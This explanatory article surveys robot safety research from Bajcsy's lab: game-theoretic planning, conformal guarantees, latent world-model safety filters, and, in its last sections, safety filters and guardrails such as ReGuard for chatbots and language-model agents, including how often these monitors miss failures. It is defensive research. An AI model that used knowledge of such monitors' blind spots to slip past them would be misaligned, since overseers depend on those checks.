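A robot can also hesitate because its safety calculation ignores what it will soon learn. *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which Bajcsy co-authored, includes that future learning in the calculation. In its main example, a self-driving car approaches someone who may be a pedestrian or a much faster Segway rider. The calculation assumes that the person will not do anything only a rider could do unless the car already assigns at least a set probability, 20 percent in one test, to the person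 being a rider. Within that limit, it prepares for the worst, including a rider who moves like a pedestrian to mislead the car and then speeds up. The car can also choose maneuvers that make the person reveal whether she is a pedestrian or a rider. The table shows results from 1,000 simulated trials in each condition, including a condition in which the person broke the assumption.

| Planner | Failures | Failures when the assumption is false | Average time when it is true |
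|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare only for the likelier type | 11% | 16.4% | 4.49 s |
| Contingency planning | 3.1% | 3.7% | 5.20 s |
| Guard against both types | 0% | 0% | 6.27 s |
| Deception Game | 0% | 3.3% | 4.73 s |

The Deception Game was nearly as fast as the most optimistic planner and had no failures while its assumption held. Its guarantee depends on that assumption, and its failure rate was 3.3 percent when the robot learned less reliably than its designers expected. For problems with up to 200 quantities in the state, Hu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to approximate the calculation, so the proof for the exact solution does not automatically cover the controller this produces.

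Later projects by the CMU Intent Lab and its collaborators continue this work. *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (2024), by Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues, combines contingency planning with game theory. The robot prepares a plan for each intention the other person might have, accounts for how they would respond to it, and estimates when their intention will become clear.

In *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (2025), Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy let a robot use its influence on people. For example, a robot arm might reach for an object first so that the person picks up a different one. In a reach-avoid game, the robot tries to reach a goal without failing along the way, and in this one it may influence the person only while it still has a safe way to back off. In *Learning Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion Robot Policies* (2024), Bajcsy,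 Loquercio, Kumar and Malik trained a robot to chase an evasive target that it could see only through its own camera.

### Which prediction errors matter

A self-driving car can mispredict the position of someone behind it by several meters without consequence, but a half-meter error about someone stepping off the curb ahead could be disastrous. In *Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (2024), Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy therefore score a prediction error by its regret, which is how much better the robot's decision could have been with a perfect prediction of what the person would do. The error about the person behind the car has zero regret because a perfect prediction would not have changed how the car drove.

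Engineers can use regret to find recorded encounters where bad predictions led to bad decisions, then retrain the predictor on them. The metric identifies failures after they have happened and does not guarantee that the robot will behave safely. Its scores also depend on how well the robot compares the decisions it could have made.

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos, Bajcsy and colleagues (2024) do offer a guarantee in *Conformal Decision Theory*. Their approach grew out of conformal prediction, a way of setting an uncertainty threshold from held-out data so that errors stay below a chosen rate under stated assumptions. Instead of adjusting the predictions, they adjust how boldly the robot acts on them:

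boldness ← boldness + η × (target loss − observed loss)

Here η sets the size of each adjustment. Suppose the loss is 1 whenever the robot passes too close to someone and 0 otherwise, and the target is 0.02. Each close pass lowers the robot's boldness by 0.98η, and each moment without one raises it by 0.02η. Offsetting one close pass therefore takes 49 moments without one, so if boldness stays within a limited range, close passes cannot occur in much more than 2 percent of the moments in a long run.

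This guarantee holds however people behave and however bad the predictions are, as long as the robot can keep its losses low by being cautious enough. But it covers only the average loss, so the robot may still pass close to someone at any particular moment. The robot also becomes more cautious only after a loss, so the guarantee is better suited to near misses, which a robot can safely learn from, than to collisions.

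## Robot safety beyond avoiding collisions

In the abstract of *What Does Safety Mean for Generalist Robots?*, an August 2026 Georgia Tech talk, Bajcsy argues that a robot meant to do almost any task needs to avoid much more than collisions. It should handle objects gently enough not to break or spill them, take into account that overheating can burn or melt things, and recognize when it is not confident about a task. An engineer can measure how many meters a robot is from hitting a wall or pedestrian, but nobody has a comparable formula for how close an open bag of candy is to spilling.

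Her Packard Fellowship provides $985,834 over five years for this work. According to Kohlhaas, the central hypothesis is that robots can handle safety in a nuanced way only if they represent the world with equal nuance. Bajcsy also wants policymakers and everyday users, as well as engineers, to be able to shape how robots behave.

### A safety filter that works from camera images

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a safety filter for a robot arm that picks up an open bag of Skittles. They first trained a world model, a network that compresses images from two cameras into a latent state and predicts how each action would change that state. They trained it on 1,300 trajectories. The arm moved at random in 1,000, picked up the bag without spilling in 150, and spilled candy in the other 150. The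 training data had to include spills because the filter can protect only against outcomes that the world model can predict.

The researchers then labeled the images that showed spilled candy and trained a small classifier to recognize a spill from the latent state. The classifier's score, ℓ, replaces the distance to a wall. It is positive when nothing has spilled and negative when something has.

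The classifier recognizes a spill only after it has happened. If someone yanks the bag up by its closed end, the candy may be certain to fall out before any of it has. Reachability analysis finds these states with a rule that looks one step ahead:

V(state) = the smaller of ℓ(state) and the highest V that any action could lead to next

Suppose ℓ is 1 while the candy is in the bag and −1 after a spill. If every available action leads to a spill, the highest V that can come next is −1, so V is −1 even before the candy spills. If slowing down a moment earlier would have kept the candy in the bag, V at that earlier moment is 1.

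The latent state contains 98,304 numbers, far too many to compute V on a grid, so Nakamura and colleagues approximated V with reinforcement learning, which improves a controller by trial and error. All the trials took place in the world model's predictions, so the arm didn't have to spill more real candy during this training.

While the arm is working, the filter checks proposed actions 15 times a second by predicting the latent state each would produce. If V in that state is above 0.3, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the arm takes the action that the safety calculation rates best. A threshold of zero would be enough if the calculation were exact, but 0.3 leaves a margin for errors.

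To test the filter on a controller that often spilled, the researchers trained one on 100 demonstrations of lifting the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed so that nothing fell out. When the bag was open, this controller spilled candy in 11 of 15 runs. The filter reduced that to four, and in three of those only a single Skittle fell out. A better controller spilled one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not seem to interfere with it.

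These samples are small, but the researchers also tested the filter more exactly in a simulated driving task, where they could compute the true unsafe set. The image-based filter kept the car safe for 240 of 250 starting states, compared with 246 for a filter that received the car's exact position.

The Skittles filter had learned only from red bags. It still prevented spills with green and purple Skittles bags and with a black cloth on the table, but it failed with classic and peanut M&M's, which come in stiffer bags. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image encoder recognized the bags as similar, but the world model had no data on how a stiffer bag moves.

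### When the world model has no relevant experience

A world model produces a prediction even for situations unlike any in its training data. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show how this can mislead a filter. They use a simulated car and a world model whose training data never included the car entering a certain forbidden area. The model predicted that if the car drove in, it would jump to a safe place outside. A filter trained on that prediction would learn that driving in is harmless.

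Their method, UNISafe, trains several networks to predict the same next state. The predictions tend to agree where the networks have plenty of data. The robot treats disagreement beyond the noise each network predicts as a sign that it lacks knowledge. UNISafe counts too much disagreement as a failure, like a spill, and includes it in the reachability calculation. The filter can then turn the robot back before it reaches a situation that the world model can't predict.

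Conformal prediction sets the limit on disagreement. Suppose the researchers hold back 99 trajectories from training and score each by how high its uncertainty gets. If they set the limit at the 95th lowest score, a new trajectory from the same source has at most a 5 percent chance of exceeding it. This guarantee limits how often UNISafe raises a false alarm by treating familiar behavior as unfamiliar. It doesn't limit how often UNISafe misses an unfamiliar situation, because the researchers have no examples of those to calibrate with.

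They tested UNISafe on 1,000 simulated attempts to pull the middle block out of a stack of three.

| Filter | Failed | Ran out of time | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 58% |
| Latent safety filter | 30% | 1% | 68% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 8% | 72% |

UNISafe cut failures by a third compared with the ordinary latent filter, but most of the prevented failures became timeouts. It also overrode about 38 percent of actions, compared with 7 percent for the ordinary filter.

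### Hazards the camera cannot see

Even in a familiar situation, a robot's sensors can miss information it needs to stay safe. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm hold a pan of wax on a hotplate. The filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. With an ordinary camera, it failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. With a thermal camera as well, it lifted the pan every time. The two filters used the same safety calculation but differed in what their world models could represent, so this result is what Bajcsy's hypothesis about representations predicts.

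The researchers then developed a version that no longer needed the thermal camera after training. They gave the world model only ordinary images as input, but trained it to predict the thermal images too. The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, though it acted earlier than the filter with a thermal camera, and at more variable temperatures. The extra training taught the robot that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but an ordinary image still shows little about how hot the wax is.

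Predicting a failure can also be harder than recognizing one. In a second experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might be empty or full of rice. A camera can show spilled rice but not whether the bottle contains any. The camera-only model had estimated the chance of a spill at below 20 percent for more than half of the actions that caused one.

Kim and colleagues used conformal prediction to choose a stricter threshold, aiming to let through about 12 percent of the pours that would spill. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only filter let through 14 percent. It also blocked most harmless pours, allowing only 18 percent when the bottle was empty. A filter that also used a touch sensor on the gripper had the same spill rate but allowed 60 percent of the harmless pours.

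### Changing what counts as failure

The Skittles filter has one definition of failure, and changing it requires new labels and a new safety calculation. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets a person set the constraint with a picture instead. To keep a robot from sweeping chocolates into one corner of a table, the person shows it a picture of chocolates in that corner. The filter then keeps the scene from becoming too similar to the picture. Training uses random images from the world model's data as possible failures, so the filter doesn't need retraining for each new picture.

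In a simulated driving task, AnySafe kept the car safe for 92.4 percent of the starting states where safety was possible, compared with 90.8 percent for a filter trained for a single fixed constraint and tested on that constraint. AnySafe's added flexibility therefore did not seem to make it less safe.

A picture doesn't show which of its details matter, though. An image of chocolates in a corner could be a warning about the corner or about the chocolates. Agrawal and colleagues settled this in advance by training the similarity measure on the positions of objects. When they used the world model's raw latent states instead, the safe rate in the driving task fell to 83.6 percent. Users can choose where the forbidden region is, but they can't use a picture to express a concern that the similarity measure ignores. AnySafe is also limited to images like those in the world model's training data.

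The CMU Intent Lab has also worked on constraints that people give in words. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (2025), by Santos, Li and colleagues, handles such constraints for robots with hand-designed descriptions of their state. *From Foresight to Forethought* (2025), by Yilin Wu, Ran Tian, Gokul Swamy and Bajcsy, presents FOREWARN, a system that uses language to choose between plans. A world model predicts the outcomes of several candidate plans, and a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, picks among them. A 2026 follow-up, *Do What You Say*, checks while the robot is running whether its actions match its stated reasoning.

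### What a guarantee about a learned model covers

Even a perfect solution for V would guarantee only that the robot avoids what its classifier recognizes as failure, in a future that its world model predicts. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their working system has no formal assurance because the world model, the classifier and the approximation of V can all be wrong.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026), which comes from outside Bajcsy's lab, examines one source of error, which arises when an encoder gives the same latent state to a safe situation and a dangerous one. A filter that relies on that latent state cannot distinguish the two, so it must either allow the dangerous action or refuse the safe one.

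To measure the problem, they group recorded actions that are similar and were taken in similar latent states. They then count the safe actions that share a group with at least one dangerous action. If 30 of 100 safe actions do, a filter that makes one decision per group must refuse at least those 30 to block every dangerous action in the data. Real filters can make finer distinctions, so the number is better for comparing encoders than for predicting how a particular filter will behave.

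Even with a poor encoder, conformal prediction can still limit how often a filter accepts a dangerous action, provided that the dangers in use resemble those in the calibration data. But the filter will typically refuse more safe actions to stay within that limit. In a visual navigation task, Mootz and colleagues found that a separate encoder trained only on safety labels led to fewer unnecessary refusals than the two designs that relied on the world model's own encoder. A second encoder can recover details that the first one dropped, but not what the sensors never recorded, so for the opaque bottle the robot needs touch or another source of information.

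### Extending the argument to chatbots

Before the Skittles experiments, *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) proposed using safety filters for AI systems in general. It defines safety as continuing to meet a person's critical needs, such as avoiding injury or financial ruin. It distinguishes these needs from values, which an AI system can trade off against one another.

Their first premise is that harm often comes from how a person and an AI system respond to each other over time. In their example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food, and the chatbot tells the child to take a bowl. That sentence isn't dangerous in itself, but the child may put a metal bowl in the microwave. A check for harmful text alone would miss the problem, while a filter that predicted what could happen next would change the advice to "a microwave-safe bowl".

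The second premise is that control theory already has reachability analysis and safety filters for this kind of problem. Bajcsy and Fisac treat a conversation as a game between the AI system and an imaginary opponent who picks the worst response the person could plausibly give. The filter replaces any output that could lead into the unsafe set.

Control theorists have mostly written their descriptions of the world by hand, which would not work for a conversation about cooking. The third premise is that generative AI can supply these descriptions instead. A language model's internal state can represent the conversation, its predictions can suggest what the person might do, and its general knowledge can help identify what counts as harm.

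This third premise is the weakest. Bajcsy and Fisac prove that their filter prevents failure if its monitor is accurate and the person behaves within the assumed limits, but the proof defines failure as any state that the AI system itself classifies as failure. Their evidence that a language model can make this judgment is a handful of exchanges with OpenAI's GPT-4, which they call anecdotal. GPT-4 recognized that a metal bowl in a microwave is dangerous, but it was answering a direct question about the hazard, which is easier than anticipating the hazard while helping with a recipe.

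The system can act safely without knowing everything about the situation. A chatbot that can't see the bowl can recommend a microwave-safe one, as long as it considers the possibility that the bowl is metal. The danger comes from possibilities that the system's representation leaves out, such as the temperature of the wax in the camera-only model. But as with pedestrians, a filter that prepares for every possible response may be too cautious to be useful. Bajcsy and Fisac expect that, for the foreseeable future, learned models will allow only statistical assurances, which don't rule out rare disasters.

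### Guardrails that recover

Pandya, Bland and colleagues, including senior co-authors Bajcsy and Fisac, put the proposal into practice for AI agents in *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025). These agents are programs that use a language model to take actions. Most guardrails for them block an output that looks unsafe, but blocking can itself be dangerous, for example if an agent stops steering a moving car. The paper's guardrail, ReGuard, is a small language model trained by reinforcement learning to detect trouble ahead and choose a safer action.

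In a simulated driving task, the program reads a text description of the car's surroundings and picks a steering command. ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3 percent of runs, compared with 44.4 percent for the best alternative without access to the simulator's exact state and 85.2 percent for a version of the guardrail with that access. OpenAI's GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning, reached the goal safely in 39.5 percent of runs. GPT-5 was not trained on the task, so the comparison is stronger evidence for the value of training on a particular hazard than for a general advantage over larger models.

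As a monitor, ReGuard flagged only 56 percent of the actions that led to a failure, because it overestimated how well it could recover afterwards. In a shopping task, where the agent had to get a cart under a $50 budget before checkout, ReGuard succeeded from seven of eight starting carts. OpenAI's GPT-4o did equally well without any special training.

One comparison in the driving task tests the third premise of *Human-AI Safety* fairly directly. Pandya and colleagues trained another kind of recovery controller with two different training signals. It succeeded in 81.9 percent of runs when the signal came from a filter with access to the simulator's exact state, but in 44.4 percent when a language model judged which actions were safe. The language model's general knowledge was a poor substitute for information about what happened to the car.

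ReGuard avoids this problem by learning from outcomes in the simulator, such as crashes and overspent budgets. Pandya and colleagues note that many tasks for AI agents have no simulator that reports outcomes reliably. Training a guardrail for the child with the bowl would require simulating the child, and Bajcsy and Fisac suggest using generative AI for that too.
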